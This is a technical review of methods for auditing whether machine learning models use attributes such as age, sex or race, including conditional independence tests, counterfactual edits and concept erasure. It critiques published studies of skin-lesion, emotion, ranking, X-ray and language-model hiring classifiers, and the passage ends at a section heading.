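Both image audits use a method from *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020). It tests whether a trained network uses a property of an image, such as the symmetry of a mole or the age of the patient. The auditor needs the property, the network's output and the true label for each image, but not the network's weights. If the output and the property are dependent given the true label, the auditor concludes that the network uses the property.

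This conclusion relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, by which two variables are dependent only if one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The output cannot cause the property, because the property exists before the network computes the output. The label could be a common cause. For example, melanoma patients may be older on average, and an accurate network gives melanomas higher scores, so age and score would be related even if the network ignored age. Holding the label fixed rules out this explanation, so if the dependence remains, the property must affect the output.

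The argument requires the label to be the only common cause. To ensure this, Reimers, Runge and Denzler describe each image as the property under test plus other features, all independent of that property once the label is known.

The method performs well when this holds. In a demonstration with artificial images of boxes and crosses, seven small patterns appeared in every box and in no cross, but the network could detect only one of them. All seven were almost perfectly correlated with the network's output. With the class held fixed, only the pattern the network detected was significantly associated with the output, while the other six had p-values between 0.38 and 0.98.

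In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 100 randomly drawn numbers, only two of which determined the class. By the end of training, the conditional independence tests flagged 2% of the inputs. However, the 100 numbers were independent of one another, which the features of a photograph rarely are.

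### Skin-lesion classifiers

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) applied the method to networks that diagnose skin lesions from close-up images. They controlled for the diagnosis and tested whether the networks used four properties that should not influence it: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the coloured patches visible in some images. For the first three they used HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images. For the patches they used 10,000 images from a larger archive, over 9,000 of which came from a study of moles in children. All the images with patches show benign lesions, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion.

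The audit covers 23 classifiers, some of which share networks. Fifteen are combinations of three network designs, two diagnoses (melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth) and several ways of merging predictions for altered copies of the same image. The other eight are the scores that one ensemble of five networks gives to eight diagnoses. Reimers and colleagues trained the models themselves from published designs, and their ensemble is much smaller than the competition winner it imitates. The classifiers were reasonably accurate, with reported AUCs between 0.80 and 0.94.

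They ran three tests at a significance level of 1%. Partial correlation subtracts the average for each diagnosis from the property and the output, then tests for a linear relationship between the residuals. The fast conditional independence test uses decision trees to check whether one variable helps predict the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel test, tests for any relationship between the residuals, but they ran it on only 1,000 images to save computing time. They counted a property as used if at least two tests were significant.

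The table shows how many of the 23 classifiers each test flagged. The last column shows the number of classifiers on which the three tests disagreed.

| Property | Partial correlation | Decision trees | HSIC | At least two tests | Tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 4 | 21 | 20 | 17 |
| Sex | 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| Skin colour | 11 | 13 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Coloured patches | 15 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 8 |

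By the majority rule, most classifiers used age and coloured patches, and few used sex. The use of skin colour varied by type of model. By this rule, 2 of the 9 melanoma classifiers, all 6 seborrhoeic keratosis classifiers and 6 of the ensemble's 8 scores used it.

The tests disagreed in 52 of the 92 combinations of classifier and property. An auditor using only partial correlation would have reported that one classifier used sex, while an auditor using only HSIC would have reported that twelve did. A small technical choice also changed the result for one melanoma network design, which tested as using sex when the auditors took the highest score among 26 altered copies of each image, but not when they took the average.

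Some disagreement between the tests is expected, because partial correlation detects only linear relationships and HSIC can also detect nonlinear ones. A majority vote reduces false alarms if the tests make different mistakes, but it can also overrule the only test that can detect a real dependence.

The 2021 audit also failed to reproduce an earlier result. In 2020, Reimers, Runge and Denzler tested a classifier of the same published design and found that lesion symmetry mattered for seborrhoeic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). The 2021 audit flagged asymmetry for all nine melanoma classifiers and none of the six seborrhoeic keratosis classifiers. The two studies used different images and tests, and the earlier result for seborrhoeic keratosis would not have been significant at the 1% threshold used in 2021.

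### Checks with meaningless features

Reimers and colleagues also tested four features that should be irrelevant: the lesion's angle in the image, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's number in the archive, and the digit that a handwriting classifier assigns to the lesion's outline. They report that the majority rule flagged 2 of 92 combinations, both involving the archive number, but their table shows a third, for symmetry about a random axis.

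The individual tests did less well. A valid test at the 1% level would flag about one of the 92 irrelevant combinations by chance. Partial correlation flagged 1, the decision-tree test 4 and HSIC 12. HSIC still flagged 7 of the 69 combinations that didn't involve the archive number, which turned out to carry some information. Its results for sex and skin colour are therefore less trustworthy than its theoretical ability to detect any dependence suggests.

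One possible cause is how the auditors calculated the p-values. They subtracted the average for each diagnosis and then shuffled the residuals across all diagnoses, but subtracting averages doesn't remove differences in spread. If the scores and the property both vary more among melanomas than among harmless moles, HSIC can give a false positive even when scores and property are independent within each diagnosis, as in Shah and Peters' example of dependent residuals. Penzel and colleagues later shuffled within each diagnosis, which avoids the problem.

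The audit's tables also show only whether each result was significant, not how large the dependence was. With 10,015 images, partial correlation is significant at the 1% level once the property explains about 0.07% of the remaining variance in the score. The tables would therefore mark a network that barely responds to age the same way as one that relies heavily on it.

The measure of skin colour came from a ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each image, so it may partly reflect lighting or the camera. The ensemble's training data also included HAM10000, so its results may not hold for new patients.

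### Does dependence show that the model uses the attribute?

The archive number is the clearest counterexample to the method's reasoning. The networks have no direct access to the number because it does not appear in the image, yet the majority rule flagged it for two of the ensemble's scores. Penzel and colleagues got the same result for two other melanoma networks they had trained on more than 33,000 images. They explain that images from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the number is a proxy for the dataset an image came from. The source can affect the number and also the output, for example through the type of camera, and controlling for the diagnosis does not remove this common cause.

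Age could be flagged for the same reason. If one clinic has older patients and a different camera, a network that responds to the camera will give different scores to older and younger patients with the same diagnosis.

Even with a single clinic and camera, features of the skin itself vary with age. Suppose a network gives melanomas an average score of 0.80 if the surrounding skin has sun damage and 0.60 if it does not. If 60% of older and 20% of younger melanoma patients have sun damage, the average score is 0.72 for older patients and 0.64 for younger ones. The test will detect this difference in a large enough sample, although the network responds only to sun damage, not to age itself.

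This example violates the method's assumption, because sun damage is not independent of age given the diagnosis. Faces also clearly violate it, since age is related to wrinkles and hair colour, and gender to hairstyle and face shape. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful features overlap and that the auditor must decide what information to count as part of each. If the auditor defines "age" to include everything in an image that varies with it, "the network uses age" means little more than that its output is related to age among images with the same label.

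Penzel and colleagues more modestly write that the method can show that information contained in a feature reaches the prediction, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. Even the first conclusion needs care, because the information may come from something else that the feature correlates with, as with the archive number.

The results are easier to defend as a fairness measurement, because when the control is the true label Y, the condition Ŷ ⊥ A | Y is equalised odds. A valid rejection for age means that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the distribution of scores differs by age. This difference matters to patients even if the network responds only to sun damage or the camera. But the test does not control for the severity or appearance of the lesion, so it cannot show whether equally severe cases get different scores.

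Other researchers had also found that a skin-lesion network responded to the coloured patches. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction. These maps cannot provide similar evidence for age or sex, because neither has a particular location in the image.

### Emotion classifiers

In *The Power of Properties*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) used the same method on two networks that recognise emotions in faces, HSEmotion-7 and ResidualMaskNet. They photographed 36 healthy people and 36 patients with facial palsy, a paralysis of one side of the face. The healthy participants posed six emotions, sometimes with electrodes attached to their faces, while the patients only smiled. They controlled for the emotion each person was asked to show.

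For each network, Büchner and colleagues tested twelve properties against the scores for seven categories (the six emotions and a neutral expression), which gives 84 combinations. The properties included age, gender, weight, facial palsy, electrodes and several measures of facial symmetry. The researchers used three nonlinear tests at the 1% significance level and reported the tests' consensus.

The result was significant in 73 of 84 combinations (86.9%) for ResidualMaskNet and 70 of 84 (83.3%) for HSEmotion-7. The paper prints 91.25% and 87.50%, which would be correct for 80 combinations. Gender was significant in 11 of 14 cases, age in 13, and facial palsy and attached electrodes in all 14.

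The number of images makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The dataset has 8,952 images of only 72 people, an average of 124 each, and some images are copies of others with the electrodes digitally removed. The tests' usual p-values are valid only if the images are independent observations, which they are not, because images of the same person share a face, a way of smiling and a gender.

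As a simplified example, suppose a network ignores gender, but 10% of the variance in its scores for a given emotion comes from differences between individual faces. With 124 images per person, the 8,952 images then provide about as much information on gender as 670 independent ones. An ordinary test comparing men's and women's average scores at the 1% level, which treats all the images as independent, would wrongly find a difference about 48% of the time.

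A sign of this problem is that the participant's identification number, one of the twelve properties tested, was significant in 12 of 14 cases. The researchers included it to check whether the networks respond to individuals. The networks do not receive the number as input, so the result suggests that scores differ between individuals or between groups recorded under different numbers. Either kind of difference would also affect the tests for gender and age.

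An auditor can account for repeated images of the same person by shuffling gender between people instead of between images, so that all the images of one person keep the same label. The sample size is then effectively the number of people. The test may still detect a real difference, but it would have far less power than a test on 8,952 independent images.

The patient group also included more women, 28 of 36 compared with 19 of 36 in the healthy group. The researchers photographed the patients with a 3D system and computed a frontal view from the scans, but they used an ordinary frontal camera for the healthy group. A network that responds to paralysis or to the camera will therefore give men and women different smile scores, even if it ignores gender.

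The surplus of female patients does not explain every finding. ResidualMaskNet recognised 96% of smiles by healthy participants without electrodes but only 61% of smiles by patients, so the surplus should lower its "happy" scores for women. Yet Büchner and colleagues found that the network attributed happiness to women more often. They also found that HSEmotion-7 had more difficulty recognising disgust in men. The surplus does not explain this difference, because only healthy participants posed disgust, but the comparison includes only 17 men and 19 women.

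The control is also imprecise, because it records which emotion people tried to show but not how well they showed it. If women smiled more broadly when asked to look happy, a network that measures only the breadth of a smile would score them higher. The requested emotion is a crude proxy for the latent factor, which is the strength of the expression. Büchner and colleagues caution that their findings do not necessarily indicate harmful bias.

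### Rankings that an auditor cannot query

*Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues, 2026) proposes Condor, a test for rankings when the auditor cannot submit new cases to the system that produced them. Condor checks in four steps whether rank and the protected attribute are independent given the recorded features.

1. Calculate how similar each pair of people is in features, attributes and rank, using a kernel for each.
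2. Use kernel ridge regression to remove what the features predict of the attributes and the ranks.
3. Calculate how far apart each pair of people still is in attributes and in rank. The distance correlation between the two, a number from 0 to 1, is higher when pairs that are far apart in one are also far apart in the other.
4. Fit a model that predicts the attributes from the features, draw 1,000 new sets of attributes from it, and recalculate the score for each. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as high as the real one.

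The last step is the model-X approach with an estimated distribution, so the test's validity depends on that estimate.

Condor's distance-based score is a rescaled version of the KCI statistic as Ferrara and colleagues define it for their comparisons, because after the usual centring, the table of distances equals −2 times the table of similarities. Any difference between the two methods' results must come from the kernels, the scaling or how each calculates its p-value.

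Like the GKCM, this statistic has no kernel on the controls, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the population score is zero if rank and attribute are conditionally independent, but they do not prove the converse.

### The two-by-two causal table

Ferrara and colleagues combine Condor with an ordinary independence test that uses no controls. The two results together give one of four verdicts.

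| | Rank and attribute independent overall | Rank and attribute dependent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given the features | No influence | Indirect influence, through the features |
| Dependent given the features | "Causally impossible" | Direct influence |

The verdicts depend on three stated assumptions: the features affect the ranking, the ranking does not affect the features, and nothing causes the protected attribute. The original hiring table would be classified as showing indirect influence, because the groups' selection rates differ overall but not when skill is held fixed.

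The altered hiring table, with equal overall rates but a gap at each skill level, falls into the "causally impossible" cell. The proof that this cell is impossible assumes that two variables are always dependent when an open causal path connects them. The altered table violates this assumption because it has two such paths whose effects cancel exactly. Group 1 has more skilled candidates, which raises its selection rate, but the model prefers group 0, which lowers it. The cancellation can be deliberate, as when a company adjusts its model until the groups have equal selection rates.

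The "direct influence" verdict is also justified only if the recorded features include every other feature that was both linked to the attribute and affected the ranking. Omitting one, such as the certificate in the earlier hiring example, can produce this verdict even if the system ignores group membership.

### How well Condor detected planted effects

Ferrara and colleagues first simulated rankings of 1,000 people. Each person's score combined a part based on the features, a part based on the protected attributes, and noise. When the protected attributes did not contribute to the score, Condor gave high p-values. When they did, its p-values were low or near the 5% threshold. Partial distance correlation, an older method, rejected conditional independence in almost every setting, including those where it was true.

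The comparison with KCI is harder to interpret. Ferrara and colleagues report that KCI failed at one extreme of the parameter that links features and attributes. But they describe this extreme in one place as features unrelated to the attributes, and in another as features that contain all the information about the attributes. The correct test result depends on which description applies.

They then used real features from COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and Adult (48,842 people from a US census dataset), again with rankings that mixed in a known share of the protected attributes. When they replaced the attributes with random noise, Condor correctly found no dependence on the noise, but KCI and partial distance correlation wrongly rejected independence. A fourth method, based on conditional mutual information, did not respond to the planted effects as it should have.

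These results appear as coloured maps of p-values, with no table of false alarm rates or power over repeated simulations. A high p-value in a setting without a planted effect is weak evidence that a test avoids false alarms, since a test with a false alarm rate of 20% would pass this check four times out of five. The claim that Condor outperforms the other methods therefore lacks the kind of evidence that Bergen and colleagues or He and colleagues provide for their tests.

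Condor also missed planted effects. On COMPAS, all the methods reported "no influence" when the attributes' share in the mixture was below one half. Any share above zero is a direct effect by design, so these are missed detections, although Ferrara and colleagues call the results correct because the influence is small. The share may overstate the effect's size, because scores predicted from race or sex alone may vary less than scores predicted from all the other features.

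The final experiment applies Condor to what the paper calls fully black-box rankings, from five datasets: COMPAS, Adult, and three others that cover law school admissions, the performance of Portuguese students, and stress among smartphone users. Condor returned "no influence" for most attributes, but "direct influence" for race in the Adult data.

However, the rankings here are the datasets' own target columns, such as income or academic performance, not the output of a ranking algorithm. The result for race therefore means that, in the census data, income differed by race among people with the same recorded features. It is not evidence that any deployed model discriminates.

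Large audits also need a lot of computing power, because the time for an exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of people ranked. Doubling that number makes the calculation take about eight times as long. Ferrara and colleagues suggest standard approximations for larger datasets.

### Language models that summarise speeches

In *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Simnacher, Keilbar and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier work from images to text. They had two language models summarise speeches from the German parliament, then tested whether the summaries still contained information about the speaker's gender or party group after controlling for the whole speech.

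A regression can't take text directly, so the researchers used neural encoders to turn the speech and its summary into vectors. They then used the projected covariance measure to test whether adding the summary's vector to the speech's vector improved predictions of gender or party group. It did for both language models, both attributes and every combination of encoders they tried.

A model that receives only the speech might at first seem certain to pass this test, just as a network is when the auditor controls for one of its own layers. Simnacher and colleagues agree that conditional independence holds automatically if the model's training data are unrelated to the speeches and speakers in the audit.

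The exception they have in mind is memorisation. Parliamentary records are public and probably appeared in the models' training data. A model trained on a speech, or on other speeches by the same person, may have learned who gave it and may reproduce phrasing associated with that person.

One demonstration uses a simple model that predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of the most similar training cases. On new data, the test rejected conditional independence about 5% of the time, as it should. On the model's own training data it rejected more often, especially when the model averaged only two cases, because each prediction then depended heavily on the outcome of the case being predicted.

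But the test controls for the speech's vector, not the speech itself, and the encoder may have left out information that the language model used. For example, if the vector loses the phrase "as a mother of three" and the summary keeps it, the summary improves the prediction of gender even though everything in it came from the speech.

Simnacher and colleagues show that the test remains valid if the speech's vector keeps everything relevant to the attribute, or everything relevant to the summary's vector. For the projected covariance measure, it is enough that the vector predicts the attribute as well as the full speech does. They concede that a learned encoder is unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

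To see how much this matters, they simulated attributes from real pairs of speeches and summaries, so they knew which information was relevant. When the vector kept that information, false alarms for categorical attributes stayed near the nominal rate at every sample size. Otherwise, the excess over the nominal rate could be negligible or rise steeply with sample size, depending on how much of the missing information the other encoders recovered. For the real audit, they therefore combined several encoders' vectors and added features from a network they had trained on separate speeches to predict the attribute.

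These precautions make lost information a less likely explanation but cannot rule it out, since all the encoders may miss the same details. An auditor could investigate further by testing the models on speeches that newly elected members gave after the models were trained. The models could not have memorised these speeches or learned about the speakers from earlier ones. If the test still rejected conditional independence, the encoders would be the more likely cause.

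Other recent audits of language models take different approaches. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) measures demographic parity without controls. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asks five language models to compare matched candidates. The models rated the candidates as tied every time when they differed only in demographic group, and also when they differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The order of the candidates influenced the verdicts, and the audit's format had an effect at least comparable to that of any demographic difference.

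## When is it better to change the attribute and watch the output?

Conditional independence tests compare different people, so they need controls that make those people comparable. If an auditor can submit cases to the model, it may be simpler to change only the attribute in one case and see whether the output changes.

### Flipping an input

This is easiest when the attribute is an explicit input, as age and sex are in COMPAS. For an attribute with two values and a person with other inputs xᵢ, the auditor computes

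Dᵢ = f(1, xᵢ) − f(0, xᵢ),

where f is the model. Dᵢ is the direct effect of the attribute on that person's output. The auditor doesn't have to predict anything from controls, so no regression error can cause a false alarm. Each person is also their own comparison, so it doesn't matter if few members of the other group resemble them.

Flipping the attribute also works where a conditional test has to fail. In the hiring network described earlier, controlling for the last layer hid the 0.2 advantage for men. But if the network takes its indicator for men from a field on the application form, changing that field changes every score by 0.2.

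But flipping the attribute misses any effect that comes through other inputs. Suppose a hiring model does not use sex but subtracts 0.10 from the score for a career break, and 40% of women and 10% of men have had one. Flipping sex changes no scores, although women score 0.03 lower on average because of the breaks. The Dutch student-grant rule had no field for migration background, so an auditor could not have flipped it.

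Some flips also create people who could not exist. If an auditor changes a 60-year-old's age to 20 but keeps their 35 years of work experience, the output is weak evidence of how the model treats real applicants.

### Swapping names in job applications

A language model that reads a CV has no separate input for sex or race, so auditors usually change the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models this way, using over 24,000 pairs of applications per model. Among OpenAI's models, a 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap.

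Pairing makes such small gaps detectable. If a model gives the two members of a pair different decisions in 5% of 24,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.14 percentage points. With 24,000 unrelated candidates from each group and a selection rate of 50%, it would be 0.46 points.

The result can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, swapped names in real CVs and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, four open-weight models showed gaps of less than 2 points. When the researchers added a description of the company's culture, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. They also read Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the demographic signal changed the decision, and none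 of it mentioned race or gender.

Changing only the name leaves other clues in place. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that hobbies and language references can still introduce bias after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks therefore also tested anonymous CVs that differed only in a college affiliation. Several models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones. However, a college can signal prestige as well as race, so this swap can change both.

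### Generating counterfactual images

An auditor needs a generative model to change a patient's apparent race in an X-ray, because the image has no name to swap. The model produces a counterfactual image, meaning the image as it would look if the attribute were different.

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues built such a generator for chest X-rays in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025). An encoder compresses the image into a code, and another network alters the code to remove information about race. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then processes this code with a chosen race label, and a decoder turns the result back into an X-ray.

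The team tests whether a diagnostic model's average output stays the same when the race label changes and the code does not. Let g(a, z) be the average output for images generated from code z with race a, and let h(z) be the average over races. They use a t-test to compare the averages of Ŷ × g(A, Z) and Ŷ × h(Z). In the population, the difference between these averages equals

E[(g(A, Z) − h(Z))²],

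which is zero only if race makes no difference at practically any code. Opposite effects cannot cancel because they are squared, as in the projected covariance measure. This is still a conditional test, with the code as the control, but the generator supplies the outputs for races that the patient does not have.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to ten neural networks on each of two public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The table shows how many networks had a significant result at the 5% level.

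| Finding the network diagnoses | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Of the 100 tests, 63 gave significant results, when chance alone would produce about 5. But 31 of the 63 have a negative t-statistic, even though the quantity being tested is an average of squares, which cannot be negative. Either the tables report a simpler comparison of scores for original and edited images, or errors in estimating g and h produced some of the results. The tables also don't show how much the scores changed.

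Ma and colleagues also checked their p-values against a measure of how often each model's output is unaffected by race. The p-values followed this measure more closely than tests of demographic parity or equality of opportunity did. For the X-rays, though, the measure uses the same generator, so the agreement doesn't show that the edited images are right.

### Changing a property step by step

In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) give an image-editing model an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and increase the strength of the edit in small steps. They record the audited model's output at each step.

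Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average absolute change in the output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. The score also captures effects that reverse, which a comparison of the first and last images would miss. For example, an age classifier might rate a young person as older when their hair turns grey and as young again when it turns white.

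Penzel and Denzler test for significance by shuffling the order of the outputs 10,000 times and recomputing the score each time. Outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have an average step of 0.1, but reordering them as 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 raises it to 0.17. A smooth response therefore stands out from the shuffled versions even if the output changes very little.

The researchers first trained three networks to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on the reverse. When they darkened a dog's fur, the predictions of both biased networks flipped, while the ordinary network still predicted a dog. Yet the three scores were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Changing the background gave scores between 0.00006 and 0.0006 and flipped no predictions, but all these results were also significant. An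 auditor should therefore look at the whole curve of outputs as well as the score and its p-value.

The results can also differ between people. Penzel and Denzler trained eight types of network to classify faces as young or old, then edited a photograph of one young person to make the hair grey. The edit changed the prediction of a DenseNet pretrained on a large image collection at 86 of about 100 points during training, compared with 5 for the same design trained from scratch. For a second young person, grey hair made almost no difference for any network. Penzel and Denzler suspect that other features linked to age, such as make-up, mattered more in that photograph.

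Some edits don't require a generative model. Penzel and Denzler tested skin-lesion classifiers by blending coloured patches into ten melanoma images. Adding a patch changed a network's output much more if half the harmless moles in its training data had patches than if none did (a score of 0.0053 against 0.0006 for a ResNet18, a common network design). On average, the patches made the biased ResNet18 classify melanomas as healthy. This is more direct evidence than the Jena group's 2021 audit could provide, because Penzel and Denzler added the patches themselves.

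### When an edit changes more than the attribute

A change in the output reveals an effect of the attribute only if the edit changed nothing else relevant. Penzel and Denzler inspected their edited images and found that when they asked the editing model to darken the background behind a cat, it mainly changed the cat. In a photograph of a dog, it changed the background as requested but also changed the dog. They switched to darkening or brightening the pixels near the edges of the image, but suspect that this sometimes affected the animal too, because the ordinary network then classified some dogs as cats.

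People can check edits to fur by eye, but they cannot confirm that only race has changed in an X-ray, because radiologists cannot see race in X-rays. Ma and colleagues used automatic checks instead. A separate classifier recognised the requested race in 89% to 94% of the edited images. They also regenerated images without changing the race, which should leave them unaltered. The differences from the originals were less than half as large as for a diffusion model without the step that removes race from the code, but about 40% larger than for a simpler generator. Because regeneration alone alters an image, it is safer to compare two generated images, one for each race, than to compare a generated image with the original.

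Neither check shows that the disease stayed the same. In CheXpert, race is associated with all five findings. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another have an enlarged heart, and the generator reproduces both rates from codes that contain no information about race. Changing the race label then adds or removes an enlarged heart in at least 10% of the images. A diagnostic model that ignores race would correctly give those images different scores, and the test would count the difference as an effect of race. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not adequately proved their key assumption that the codes capture all the relevant factors.

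Edits and conditional tests can also give conflicting results for the same networks. Penzel and Denzler ran three conditional independence tests on the cat and dog networks, controlling for the animal's true class. Most of the tests indicated that both biased networks used the brightness of the background and that the ordinary one did not. Yet in the first edited photograph, changing the background affected the biased networks less than the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that background brightness correlates with fur colour in the photographs, so the outputs of a network that responds to fur also correlate with the background. The tests also gave different results from one another, as one rejected independence for every network and both properties, while another never rejected it.

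### Removing the attribute from the representation

An auditor with access to a network's internal values can remove the attribute from the representation without changing the input. If the output then changes, the network may have been using the attribute.

Karvonen and Marks do this with language models. At each layer they average the network's internal vectors for two groups, such as texts about Black and white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction u, which they scale to length 1. They then replace every vector v by

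v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the vector's position along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two group averages. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, every vector ends up at 2.

The researchers developed this method to reduce bias, but it also provides evidence about what causes the bias. It cut gaps of up to 12 points to less than 2.5 in every case and usually to less than 1. The race direction came from texts that stated or implied a person's race, yet removing it also reduced the gaps between candidates from different colleges. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it.

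The intervention damaged some models more than others. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma-3 models. Setting the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An output can therefore change because the intervention damaged the model. To check for this, an auditor could remove a random direction of similar importance and see whether the outputs change as much.

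Removing one direction also leaves nonlinear traces of the attribute, as the erasure experiments on chest X-rays showed. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that even the nonlinear methods before theirs left gender partly recoverable from representations of short biographies. If the output stays the same after removal, the network may still be using what remains.

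More thorough removal can destroy other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that in controlled settings, existing methods either left a lot of information about the attribute or lost everything useful. The damage also depends on the method. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods on the same kind of biographies after reducing the accuracy of gender predictions to about chance. With their method, a classifier could still identify a person's profession 74% of the time, compared with about 56% and 61% for two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method. An auditor could therefore see very different changes in the same network's output depending on which method they used.

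Some of the loss is unavoidable if the attribute is related to a legitimate factor. Simai and colleagues simulated data in which the attribute depended on one of three other factors. As this dependence grew, their method lost more of that factor but kept the other two almost intact.

Such a loss can look like an effect of the attribute. In the original hiring table, moving both groups' average skill feature to the midpoint would lower the predicted selection rate by 10 points in group 1 and raise it by 10 points in group 0, even though the model never used group membership. Karvonen and Marks reduce this risk by finding their directions in synthetic texts designed to isolate race and gender.

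### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a recorded input | Ability to query the model | The altered case is realistic | The attribute's direct effect on each person's output |
| Edit an image or text | Ability to query the model, and a way of making the edits | The edit changes the attribute and nothing else relevant | The change in output when the attribute appears different |
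| Remove the attribute from the representation | The network's internal values, and examples labelled with the attribute | Removal is complete and does no other damage | The change in output when the network can no longer use the attribute |
| Conditional independence test | Records of output, attribute and controls | The regressions are accurate, the groups overlap, and the controls capture the relevant factors | The dependence that remains among people with the same controls |

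If the attribute is a recorded input and the auditor can query the model, changing it and watching the output is the best way to measure its direct effect. The choice is less clear for images and texts, because a poor edit can mislead an auditor as much as a poor choice of controls. Swapping a name in a text is easier to check than changing race in an X-ray. Removing clues to the attribute is most useful as a second source of evidence, particularly when a gap between groups persists after the obvious clues are gone.

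### An effect at rare feature values

Flipping the attribute can also reveal effects that are almost undetectable in observed data. Suppose a lender's model uses sex only when scoring applicants who have worked at sea for over 20 years, and lowers women's scores in that group by 0.20. The group makes up 1% of all applicants, and 95% of its members are men.

A file of 2,000 applicants contains about 20 such people and, on average, one woman among them. In more than a third of such files there is no woman at all. The GCM's target is

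0.01 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.000095.

If the residual products have a standard deviation of 0.05, T centres on about 0.08, so the test rejects only slightly more often than it would for a fair model. The auditor would need about two million applicants to detect the effect 80% of the time. A kernel test or the weighted GCM can give these people more weight, but it would still have to estimate the effect from one woman.

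When an auditor flips sex for the same 2,000 applicants, the score changes by 0.20 for each of the 20 people with long careers at sea and stays the same for everyone else. The average change is only 0.002, so the auditor has to examine the individual differences. If the file contains nobody with such a career, the auditor can invent some applicants, but only if they think to test that combination of sex and career.

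### When only records exist

All three interventions require access to the system itself, but auditors often have only its past outputs. The company behind a ranking may refuse to let outsiders submit new cases, which is the situation Condor was designed for. If recruiters overruled some of a model's recommendations after interviews, the auditor cannot rerun those interviews with a different candidate. In such cases the auditor can use a conditional test on the records, but must still meet its requirements for controls, overlap and accurate regressions.

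The same applies when a company has replaced the model that made the decisions. Testing the new model is a poor substitute, because the direction of bias can change between versions, as it did among OpenAI's models between 2023 and 2024. If the 2023 model rejected a candidate, a test of the 2026 model reveals little about that decision, so an audit has to rely on what the employer recorded at the time.

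## What can an auditor conclude from a significant or a non-significant result?

When an auditor works from past records, either a significant or a non-significant result can have several explanations. The two-by-two causal table gives only one verdict for each combination of results. The next table lists the main alternatives, with a check for each.

| Result | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
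| Rejection | The model responds to the attribute or to a clue to it | Change the attribute and watch the output, if the model is still available |
| Rejection | The controls omit a relevant factor or measure it with error | Measure the factor better for some people, or calculate how large the omission or error would have to be |
| Rejection | The output influenced who is in the records | Repeat the test on everyone the model scored |
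| Rejection | The test raises too many false alarms on data like these | Run the test on simulated data in which the null hypothesis is true |
| No rejection | Any dependence is too small to matter | See whether the whole confidence interval lies within a margin chosen in advance |
| No rejection | There are too few people, or the groups overlap too little | Plant an effect of known size and see how often the test detects it |
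| No rejection | Opposite gaps cancel | Test each stratum separately, or use the weighted GCM |
| No rejection | The controls absorb the effect | Repeat the test without each control that someone could dispute |

### Who is missing from the records

Records can mislead even if every entry is accurate. Suppose all applicants have the same control values, and a lending model gives half of each group a high score and the other half a low score. Loan officers then approve every high scorer, and they approve 50% of the low scorers in group 1 and 20% in group 0.

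The model treats the groups alike, and the officers favour group 1. But if the auditor's file contains only approved borrowers, 67% of those in group 1 have high scores (0.50/0.75), compared with 83% in group 0 (0.50/0.60). In a large enough sample, a conditional independence test will reject independence, and the model will appear to favour group 0.

When the model is fair, this false effect arises only if entry into the file depends on the output in different ways for the two groups. An auditor who knows the approval rates can correct it by counting each low scorer twice in group 1 and five times in group 0, which restores the equal shares. Without those rates, the auditor needs the scores of the rejected applicants.

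### Controls that hide unfairness

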